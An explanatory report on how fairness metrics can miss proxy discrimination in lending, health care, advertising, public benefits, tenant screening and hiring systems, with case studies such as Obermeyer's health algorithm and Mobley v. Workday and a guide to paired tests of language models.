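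Increasing a group's share of the training data is a common remedy for bias, but it mattered much less in these experiments. Removing the disadvantaged group from training clearly changed the gap in only three of the eight comparisons, and one of those changes was an improvement. When Ceccon and colleagues had falsified 20% of the group's good outcomes, the group tended to fare slightly better if it was left out of training than if it was included. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that collecting more records doesn't help if the records are wrong.

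In practice, testers rarely have an unaltered dataset for comparison, so Ceccon and colleagues propose looking for a group whose good and bad outcomes the model has unusual trouble telling apart, since false records make outcomes look more random. This worked in most of their experiments, where they falsified records at random. It could mislead a tester at the bank, where the false records follow the district exactly. With the true outcomes, the bank's score ranks a random good payer in group B above a random bad one 58% of the time, counting ties as half. With the false records, the figure rises to 83%, so the group's outcomes look easier to predict.

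A more dependable check uses a second outcome that the organisation didn't produce. For Eastside, this could be rent payments or repayments on loans from other lenders. If people whom the bank recorded as bad risks have paid others reliably, the bank's records are wrong.

### Missing outcomes for people who were refused

The bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The bank knows the outcomes for its 1,200 borrowers but not for the 400 people it refused in each group. If everyone it refused in group B would have repaid, the group's true positive rate would be 50%, and if none would have, it would be 100%. The range for group A is 60% to 100%. These ranges overlap so much that the tester cannot tell which group the bank treats better.

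Some lenders drop refused applicants and evaluate the model only on people with known outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that this can be highly misleading, especially for fairness measures. Other lenders fill in the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference. If the bank assumes that everyone it refused would have defaulted, it recreates the false records above. If it assumes that refused people would repay as often as approved people in the same group, both true positive rates are 60%, which only repeats the approval rates.

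A better prediction model can help. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses one to estimate fairness for everyone, including the people refused. But the model is trained only on approved people, so a tester should repeat the estimate with different assumptions and report the range. Lending to a random sample of refused applicants gives direct evidence of whether they would repay. If the bank approved 40 of the 400 refused people in each group, about 20 from Eastside would repay, but none from group A. The bank would lose money on the other 60 or so loans, so it may prefer to buy records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

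Testers who have only the approved cases often compare loan outcomes across groups, reasoning that a group held to a higher standard should repay more often. At this bank, only 67% of approved borrowers in group B repay, against 100% in group A, so the comparison wrongly suggests leniency towards B. The profit test that Coots and colleagues used in their lending audit has the same weakness. They acknowledge that it would miss a lender who rejected minority applicants at random and offered fair terms to the rest.

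A system can also seem fair because its decisions change who counts as qualified. Suppose the bank approves Eastside's 200 good payers but charges them so much interest that they default. They now count as bad payers, and group B's true positive rate is again 100%. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) describes this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, using the example of judges who decide whether to detain or release prisoners. To avoid this, the tester should define a good payer as someone who would have repaid on standard terms. That usually means estimating the effect of the interest rate, for instance from similar borrowers who paid different rates.

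### Screening before the model

Now suppose the bank stops advertising in Eastside and nobody there applies. The model then gets only 600 applications from group B and approves all of them. The approval rate is 100% for group B and 60% for group A, and the true positive rate is 100% for both. The impact ratio is 0.6, but this time group A seems to be the disadvantaged group. The model hasn't changed, and the same 200 good payers still have no loan.

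Dwork and colleagues show how advertising can discriminate while treating everyone with similar credit alike. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 belong to a minority. Ninety of them have low credit scores, as do 90 of the other 900 people. An advertiser shows everyone with a low score a message designed to drive them away. The advertiser loses 90% of the minority but only 10% of the others, and a tester who later examines the applications will find hardly anyone from the minority.

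To detect early screening, a tester can compare the people who applied with the people who could have. In this example, 1,000 eligible people from group A applied, but only 600 of the 1,000 eligible people from group B did. Chien and colleagues describe a similar comparison in a 2022 settlement between the US Department of Justice and Meta over housing adverts on Facebook. Meta agreed to reduce the differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it.

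Adding people to a group can distort a fairness metric as much as removing them. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that police start arresting Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them before trial because they pose little risk. Suppose a court had been detaining 100 of the 500 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 20%. If the new arrests added 500 more defendants who would not have reoffended, and the court released them all, the rate would fall to 10%, so a policy that harms Black people would improve the metric.

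A system can also take in bias through a score that another company calculated. Chien and colleagues call this cascading bias and give the example of credit scores, which landlords, insurers and employers use in their own systems. A tester who accepts the credit score as neutral and examines only the landlord's model will miss any bias in the score, so the score needs the same tests as the model.

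### Equal quality with unequal consequences

Some systems produce text for a person to use in making a decision. These systems have no approval rate to compare, so developers often compare the quality of the text for each group. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested whether equal quality leads to equal treatment in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four versions of each, identical except for names and email addresses typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicants. Five small language models then summarised the résumés.

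Zollo and colleagues scored each résumé summary with ROUGE, a common measure of how many words a text shares with a reference summary. For every model, the average scores of the four groups were within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so an employer might have chosen it and reported that it treated everyone equally. The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager deciding whom to interview from the summaries. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, the simulated manager chose white applicants about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the underlying résumés were the same. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%.

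The gap could have come from the simulated manager, which also received the names. To check, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The manager's choices were then much less biased, so the summaries were probably the main cause.

Two summaries by the model Qwen-2 show what ROUGE can miss. The summary of "Diego Hernandez's" résumé received a higher ROUGE score than the summary of the identical résumé under the name "John Harris" (0.42 against 0.33). But the Hernandez summary was about a quarter shorter and less positive, and it described him only as "dedicated", while Harris was "dedicated and compassionate". The simulated manager interviewed Harris and rejected Hernandez. Across all the résumés, differences in length, tone and the use of words that suggest emotional intelligence or reliability matched the interview gaps better than differences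 in ROUGE scores did.

A gap of 5% is about a dozen interviews among 250 résumés, and no human manager took part. The models are also small and now old. The experiment is good evidence that a quality score can miss a difference that matters, but weak evidence about the size of any gap in real hiring. A tester with access to the employer's process should give the summaries to the people who make the decisions and compare whom they choose.

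### Gaps without proxy discrimination

Large gaps can also appear without proxy discrimination. Suppose a second bank judges all applicants by their own payment records, as accurately as the available data allow. People with a clean record have an 80% chance of repaying, and everyone else has a 40% chance. The bank approves everyone with a clean record, which means 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B.

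| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 89% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 57% | 18% |
| Repayment among approved | 80% | 80% |

The gap in true positive rates is almost as large as at the first bank, yet this bank treats any two people with the same record alike. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group's error rates depend on how risk is distributed within the group as well as on the standard it faces. They call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates average over people far from the cut-off, while discrimination in their sense concerns who gets approved at the cut-off. Such a gap could still support a disparate-impact claim if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

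Corbett-Davies and Goel use the real example of COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. In the Florida county that supplied the data, police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. When base rates differ this much, an accurate score with a single cut-off will usually give different false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own risk model on the data, and it was about equally good at ranking defendants of each race (AUC 0.76 and 0.75). They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but only by discarding so much that the AUC for Black defendants fell to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A developer could therefore pass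 this test by making the system less accurate for the group the test is meant to protect.

These conclusions depend on the rearrest records, which may contain label bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge this, but argue that real differences in reoffending, which past discrimination partly caused, do not make an accurate prediction unfair.

*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a way to tell the two banks apart by combining two tests that are unreliable separately. One compares approval rates, and the other compares repayment rates among approved borrowers. The combined test flags possible discrimination only if a group gets fewer loans and also repays more often. At the second bank, group B gets fewer loans but repays exactly as often as group A, so the test correctly flags nothing. Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police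 stops in California and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

Gaebler and Goel proved that when both tests point the same way, the conclusion is correct, provided that group B's share of applicants either only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of repayment rises. This assumption was roughly true in their data from lending, education and criminal justice, but it is false at the first bank, where group B makes up none of the applicants with a score of 0%, all of those at 50% and 67%, and none of those at 100%. The combined test does not flag that bank either, because the bank approves both groups at the same rate. They suggest that a failure of the assumption may be a sign that someone is ignoring useful information to hide discrimination. A tester who has the scores can check the assumption with a simple chart.

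Another common test compares people who are alike in legitimate respects, usually with a regression. In 2021 New York's financial regulator used one to investigate complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. According to Chien and colleagues, the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank could point to factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. The result depends heavily on what the tester holds constant. Leaving out a legitimate factor can make an innocent difference look like discrimination. Conversely, Coots and colleagues point out that if a tester holds constant every input of a model that never sees race, the regression will show no effect of race, whatever the model does to each group. At the first bank, district would explain every refusal in group B. The tester should run the comparison with and without each suspected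 proxy and report both results.

No set of metrics could settle every case. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proves that two very different situations can produce identical data on outcomes, group membership and scores, so no test that uses only those data can distinguish them. Access to the inputs helps little unless the tester also knows what they mean or what causes what. The first bank's figures would look the same whether it had ignored payment histories from Eastside or nobody had recorded any, so the tester has to ask what information existed and why the bank didn't use it.

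The table lists what each metric can miss and a test to run alongside it.

| Metric | What it misses | Complementary test |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, demographic parity | Errors that cancel out within a group; people screened out before they apply | True and false positive rates; applications compared with the eligible population |
| True and false positive rates | False or missing outcomes; gaps that come only from differences in risk | A second, independent outcome; loans to a random sample of refused applicants; approval and repayment rates together |
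| Calibration | A score that ignores information about one group | Retraining with more data about individuals; comparison of how widely each group's scores spread |
| Any metric for one attribute at a time | Combined subgroups, and subgroups defined by a proxy | A search over combinations of attributes and suspected proxies, confirmed on fresh data |
| Repayment or profit among approved people | Good payers who were refused | Approval rates; outcomes for a sample of refused applicants |
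| Regression with the model's inputs held constant | Proxies among those inputs | The same regression with and without each suspected proxy |
| Quality scores for generated text | Differences that change what a reader decides | Decisions by real readers, with a version that hides names from the model |

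## Deployed systems in which proxies reproduced group bias

The evidence in the cases below varies in strength. Researchers measured the bias in a US health algorithm, and the algorithm's maker confirmed the result. The Dutch government admitted indirect discrimination in its checks on student grants. Meta, the tenant-screening company SafeRent, the insurer Allstate and the lender Earnest all settled, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The claims against the hiring software company Workday are still allegations.

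### Health care: cost as a measure of need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. At the hospital they studied, the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

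The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. Cost is a proxy for the outcome rather than for the group, as a postcode is. Using it introduces label bias because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 1.90 active illnesses on average and cost $8,442 a year, or about $4,400 per illness. White patients had 1.20 and cost $7,540, or about $6,300 per illness.

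Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, using the race patients had reported to the hospital. They had unusually good access to the software's inputs and scores, the quantity it was built to predict, and the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of the software's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

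The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing white patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the number of conditions was equal. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A count of conditions treats mild and severe illnesses alike, but laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

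Two routine checks would have found no bias against Black patients in the software. It was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. Black patients also made up 12% of the patient records but 17.7% of automatic selections, so they were selected at about 1.6 times the white rate. A tester who calculated only an impact ratio might have looked for bias against white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable, well-measured quantity. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared the scores with the patients' health.

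According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. The study did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its Impact Pro software that October. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

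The software predicted cost accurately, but that is not evidence that the programme reached the patients who needed it most. Its defenders can fairly point out that sicker patients do usually cost more and that doctors also had a say below the automatic cut-off. The researchers call the choice to predict cost reasonable in some respects. These points explain how a careful developer could have made the mistake.

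Later researchers used the case to develop checks that need less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests AEquity, a method that compares possible prediction targets by how well a model can learn them for each group. The test used a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines the choice of inputs. Adding an input can make a model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need if, once the other inputs are known, the input is related to cost and need in opposite directions. In that situation, accuracy on the recorded outcome is a poor reason to keep the input.

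### Advertising: Facebook's audience tools

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. In 2019 Facebook settled lawsuits by fair-housing and civil rights groups and replaced the tool for housing, job and credit adverts with Special Ad Audiences, which ignored age, sex and postcode when it looked for similar users. Lookalike Audiences remained available for other adverts.

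Because both versions were available, outsiders could run a rare controlled comparison. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues uploaded lists that they had deliberately skewed by sex, age or race, had each version build an audience from the same list, and measured who was in the resulting audiences. For sex and age, the new version reproduced the list's skew almost as strongly as the old one. The remaining data about users' activity evidently carried much of the information that Facebook had removed, so an inspector who checked only the list of inputs would have missed the problem.

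This experiment shows that the tool could reproduce a skew, but not how often real advertisers uploaded skewed lists or who lost a home or a job as a result. The researchers had only an advertiser's access, so they could not identify which data acted as proxies.

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice alleged that Meta's housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics, and settled with the company at the same time. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to drop Special Ad Audiences. It also agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts, because an advert can reach a skewed audience even if the advertiser targets everyone. Chien and colleagues report that the settlement specifies a privacy-enhanced version of BISG, the surname-and-address method, for estimating users' race. By the end of 2023 Meta had to keep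 the difference between eligible and actual audiences within 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts by sex and 81.0% by estimated race.

Meta settled without admitting a violation. It removed the protected attributes, as the plaintiffs had asked, but the experiment shows why a settlement should specify a result to measure as well as inputs to delete. Other complaints remain unproved. A group of truck drivers alleges that Facebook steered job adverts by age and sex, and a woman named Liapes alleges that it showed women fewer adverts for life insurance.

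### Public benefits: Dutch checks on student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a larger grant. The state education agency DUO checks whether they live where they say they do, partly through home visits. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used an algorithm to help choose whom to check. The algorithm was a simple set of risk points, with no machine learning, and it did not use nationality or ethnic origin.

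The agency gave students a higher risk score if they were in vocational education instead of university, were young, or lived close to their parents. Each criterion has an intuitive connection to the fraud. For example, a student registered two streets from their parents could easily still be living with them. But students with a migration background were more often in vocational education and more often lived near their parents, so the agency selected them for checks more often.

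Journalists from Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher-education news agency exposed the pattern in June 2023. They asked lawyers about the accused students they had defended, and roughly 97% of those students had a migration background. This was a strong warning, but the figure is a poor measure of the bias because students who hire a lawyer are not a random sample of those the agency checked. The government then commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate. PwC found indirect discrimination, and the education minister apologised in March 2024.

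The agency held no data on students' origins, so the auditing organisation Algorithm Audit obtained aggregate figures from the national statistics office, which could link students to their own and their parents' countries of birth. These figures confirmed that students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores more often. In a further audit published in 2025, Holstege and colleagues examined the records of more than 250,000 students with a clustering tool that needs no data on origin. The tool looks for groups of similar students with unusual scores, and it highlighted the same disparities as the official figures. The researchers' simulations showed that such a tool can also report bias where there is none, so testers should treat its results as leads to investigate.

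A routine review of inputs would have found no prohibited variables. Checking how many inspections uncovered fraud might also have reassured the agency, because an agency that inspects mainly one group will find most fraud in that group. Inspecting a random sample of students would have shown whether the criteria predicted fraud at all, and whether they did so equally well for each group.

The agency's best defence was that the criteria were relevant and that it had never intended to select by origin. Lack of intent is no defence to indirect discrimination in European law, and relevance needs evidence. In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the checks were discriminatory and unlawful. The government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, including those whose cases were flawed only in how the agency had selected them.

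### Tenant screening: SafeRent

SafeRent Solutions sells US landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a reliable tenant. Two Massachusetts applicants, one of them a Black woman named Mary Louis, sued the company in 2022 on behalf of others like them. Both applicants used housing vouchers, public assistance that pays part of the rent directly to the landlord.

The main alleged proxy was credit history. Chien and colleagues quote the argument that Black and Hispanic applicants and voucher holders are more likely to have poor credit histories and therefore low scores. The plaintiffs also objected that the score left out vouchers. A voucher guarantees much of the landlord's monthly income, so an old credit-card debt is a weaker predictor of whether the rent will be paid. A model that counts the debt but not the voucher overstates the risk for applicants who have both.

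The plaintiffs learned of the problem when landlords turned them down. They could see their own results but not the model, and the public record contains no tested figure for the gap between racial groups. A routine validation could easily have shown that credit history predicts missed payments among tenants in general. To address the plaintiffs' complaint, the tester would have had to repeat the validation for voucher holders alone and measure the rent still unpaid after the voucher payment.

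In 2023 a judge allowed a racial discrimination claim against SafeRent to proceed, despite the company's argument that landlords decide whom to accept. A landlord who receives a score and a recommendation without the reasons has little basis for overruling them, which weakens that argument. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.28 million and agreed to change how it screens voucher holders. It admitted no wrongdoing, and the claim that its score discriminated by race remains unproved.

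### Credit and insurance: colleges and credit scores

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a US company that refinances student loans, over its automated lending decisions. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely to have attended colleges with high default rates, so the variable lowered their scores more often than those of white applicants.

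The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact. The public settlement does not give approval rates by race, so outsiders cannot calculate an impact ratio. A routine accuracy test would probably have supported using the rate, since former students of the same college are financially similar in some ways. But the rate describes other people's repayments, so using it penalises a reliable borrower for what former classmates did. Earnest settled without admitting the allegations and agreed to introduce testing and controls. The case relied partly on state law, which the federal credit rule of 2026 did not change.

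An outsider can test whether a proxy affects a system's decisions with almost no access to the system. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested loan quotes from Upstart for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,499 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Comparing a few colleges can show that an applicant's college affects the price, but not how Black applicants fare overall.

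Upstart disputed the group's conclusions but agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its model. When the firm issued its final report in 2024, it and Upstart still disagreed over whether the company should adopt an alternative model with smaller racial gaps. They could not agree on how much uncertainty about accuracy a lender should have to accept.

In 2001 policyholders sued the insurer Allstate, alleging that its credit-based scoring led it to charge minority customers unfairly high premiums. Allstate denied discrimination but agreed in 2007 to introduce a new pricing algorithm. Because it kept no records of customers' race, it could not identify the people the settlement was supposed to help. In a case that began in 2022, Black homeowners allege that State Farm's software predicted more fraud from Black policyholders and subjected their claims to closer scrutiny. In 2023 the court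 found the allegations plausible enough for part of the case to continue, a much lower standard than proof.

### Hiring: Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruiting software to more than 11,500 organisations. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and that all of them rejected him. The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

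The alleged proxies are ordinary parts of a résumé. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that they also allege Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and could therefore reproduce old hiring patterns. Workday disputes this. Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, alleges that such tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

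Mobley suspected automated screening partly because some rejections arrived within hours. Such fast rejections suggest that nobody read the applications closely, but a simple qualifications rule could produce them as quickly as a biased score. The number of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance of success, fewer than 1 in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But chances vary greatly between people and jobs, and the calculation doesn't show how a similar white or younger applicant would have fared.

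#### The dispute over evidence

No public figures yet show how Workday's scores differ between groups. The company says it rigorously tests its products for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it could withhold the test data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Attorney-client privilege therefore protected the data and results, even though a company fact sheet mentioned the testing. Outsiders can't treat the tests as evidence of fairness, but the ruling doesn't mean that the tests found bias.

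The plaintiffs also failed to obtain applicant data through Workday, because the judge found that the data belonged to Workday's customers and that Workday had no right to demand it. Some of the customers the plaintiffs approached told them to ask Workday. The judge ordered Workday to hand over demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools in its hiring.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday based several arguments on these gaps in November 2026. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its features ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data did not include ages. If Workday describes them accurately, these are serious weaknesses in the plaintiffs'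 case. They do not show that the tools treat people equally, because an analysis without ages cannot detect an age gap.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in the company's favour. Most applications fail at any employer, so people who joined a lawsuit over rejections would report many of them even if the features had lowered their chances. A better test would compare each group's interview rate at the 112 employers before and after they switched the features on, and use the other employers to allow for changes in the job market.

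Workday's central defence is that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Employers configure the features, and recruiters decide whom to reject. The strength of this defence depends on how recruiters use the scores. If they read every application, a low score may do little harm. But if they start at the top of a ranked list and stop when they have enough candidates, everyone below that point has effectively been rejected because of their score. Logs of which applications recruiters opened would show which of these happened.

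#### Where the case stands

The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which applicants over 40 could choose to join. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts had taken, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

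In June 2026 the judge also let Hughes's disability claim continue. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes it as a claim about "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment history. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that this part of the decision was procedural. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add the proxy allegations, and the judge disagreed. She did not decide whether the software infers illness. In the same ruling she held that California law could make Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring decisions, whether or not its customers are liable.

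The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes, which Workday says would include millions of applicants over six years. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she rules for the plaintiffs on both, they will have established only that they can sue as a group.

### Who found the bias, and with what access

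| System | Who raised it, and with what access | How long it ran | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health algorithm | Academic researchers with inputs, scores and health records | At least 2013 to 2019 | Bias measured; maker confirmed it |
| Facebook's Special Ad Audiences | Academic researchers with an advertiser's account | About three years | Skew shown by experiment; legal claim settled |
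| Dutch student-grant checks | Journalists with lawyers' case files; later auditors with official statistics | About eleven years | Government admitted indirect discrimination |
| SafeRent | Rejected applicants with their own results | Not established | Settled without admission |
| Earnest | State attorney general with legal powers to demand records | Not established | Settled without admission |
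| Workday | Rejected applicants, then lawyers with partial court-ordered access | Proposed classes cover six years | Allegations only |

Outsiders first made all of these problems public. Internal testing may have caught others, since a company that finds and fixes a proxy before launch has little reason to announce it. These cases show that people without access to a model can detect a serious problem, especially if they can submit their own inputs, as they could with Facebook. Only the health researchers, who had nearly all the information a tester could want, could explain in detail how the bias arose.

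People also need to know that an algorithm is involved before they can challenge it, and Chien and colleagues point out that organisations sometimes don't disclose this. They examined 15 US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination, found through legal databases and general searches up to May 2025. The collection is incomplete because many state and agency records are not searchable, and it omits cases that nobody noticed. Some cases involve no proxy. For example, the tutoring company iTutor settled a claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which an inspector could have found by reading the rule.

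#### How legal investigations differ from academic tests

Academic fairness tests usually assume a complete dataset and a model that doesn't change. Chien and colleagues found that investigators often receive incomplete or inconsistent records because a company documented its system badly or withheld material. Investigators may have to reconstruct an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs. If a company kept only the records from after it corrected a model, even a statistically perfect analysis will miss the earlier discrimination.

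Public reporting rules can give outsiders some of the data they otherwise lack. US mortgage lenders must publish data on their applications, including applicants' race. A federal regulator used these data to study racial gaps at credit unions, and mortgage applicants cited its research when they sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023. Job applicants have no comparable source, which helps explain why the Workday plaintiffs spent years arguing over data.

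Courts generally want evidence that a statistically significant gap is also large enough to be practically important, and that the challenged practice caused it. An academic can publish a finding that a hiring system's results differ by race, but a plaintiff has to show whether the score, the employer's settings or the recruiter produced the difference. The plaintiff may also need a reliable way to identify everyone affected, which is difficult when an organisation has no data on race, as it was in the Allstate settlement.

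Many academic fairness methods are poorly suited to finding a less discriminatory alternative for a court. They train one model to satisfy a fairness metric and accept some loss of accuracy, which a defendant can easily object to. Chien and colleagues suggest starting instead from the Rashomon effect, the statistical term for when many different models predict an outcome about equally well. Some of these models may have much smaller gaps between groups, but Chien and colleagues note that investigators still lack an efficient way to search for them. The homeowners in the State Farm case ask in their complaint whether an equally valid way of processing claims exists, but they would need the company's data to build one.

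## Paired tests of language models with proxy cues

The advocacy group that requested loan quotes for graduates of Howard and New York University was running a small paired test, a method researchers developed to study human employers. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), two economists answered newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each one a name that sounded white or African American. Applicants with white-sounding names got one callback for about every 10 résumés, compared with one for about every 15 for applicants with African American-sounding names, according to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications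 to 108 large US companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points.

A tester can send a language model the same résumé under different names and compare its judgments, because the model can judge each version in a separate request with no record of the other. An employer who received both versions would probably notice. If the cue that differs is indirect, such as a name or a dialect, each pair also tests for discrimination by proxy.

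### Designing the pairs

A tester who wants to know whether a hiring model treats Black applicants worse could proceed as follows.

1. Choose a cue of group membership, such as a name, a dialect, a neighbourhood, a hobby or a writing style, and prepare several examples of it for each group.
2. Write applications of varying quality, and change nothing in them except the cue.
3. Ask for the kind of answer that the real system gives, whether that is a rating, a yes or no, or a ranking.
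4. If one request contains several applications, put each group in each position equally often.
5. Send some requests again unchanged, to see how often the answer changes by itself.
6. Plant a known disparity in the results and check that the analysis finds it.
7. Calculate the detection floor.
8. Name the main comparison in advance, and correct the others for the number of tests.

The applications have to leave the model something to decide. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to judge how much pain a patient was in. In a pilot, the descriptions included the patient's own rating, and the four models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers. This would have hidden any bias, so the researchers removed the rating. Similarly, a cue can rarely change the decision of a system that accepts nearly everyone,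 so borderline applications are the most informative.

Keeping everything except the proxy cue fixed can be difficult. In a side experiment in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) varied the wording of their instructions. Under one wording, applications with Black-sounding names averaged 3.01 on a five-point scale and those with white-sounding names averaged 3.43. But their schedule had accidentally assigned the Black-sounding names to weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the wording made practically no difference to the gap. A tester can catch this mistake by checking that every application appears equally often with each group's names.

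### A worked significance test

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs of applications to a hiring model and gets these invented results.

| | Other version accepted | Other version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version accepted | 510 | 30 |
| Minority version refused | 60 | 400 |

The model refuses 46% of the minority versions and 43% of the others, a gap of 3 points. The 910 pairs with matching decisions give no information about which group the model favours. If the cue had no effect, the remaining 90 pairs should split roughly 45 to 45. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

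(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the cue has no effect, is about 0.16%. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which would lower the statistic to 9.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 5 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the tester had compared 46% with 43% as if they came from two unrelated groups of 1,000 people, the p-value would have been about 18%. The impact ratio would not have raised a warning either, because acceptance rates of 54% and 57% give a ratio of 0.95.

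The detection floor is the smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting. It depends on how many pairs there are and how many of them split, and a common formula for it is 2.8 times the standard error. Here the standard error is √90 / 1,000, or 0.95 points, so the floor is about 2.7 points. Four times as many pairs would halve it.

#### Random changes and repeated cases

Some pairs get different answers for reasons unrelated to the cue, since many models answer differently when they receive the same prompt twice. Young and Matthews measured this noise and found that one model changed its decision about strong opioids in 18% of repeated prompts. Changing the patient's race or sex altered the decision about as often. A tester who only counted changed decisions would have mistaken the noise for discrimination. McNemar's test is less vulnerable because it compares the number of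 changes in each direction, and random changes should go in both directions equally often.

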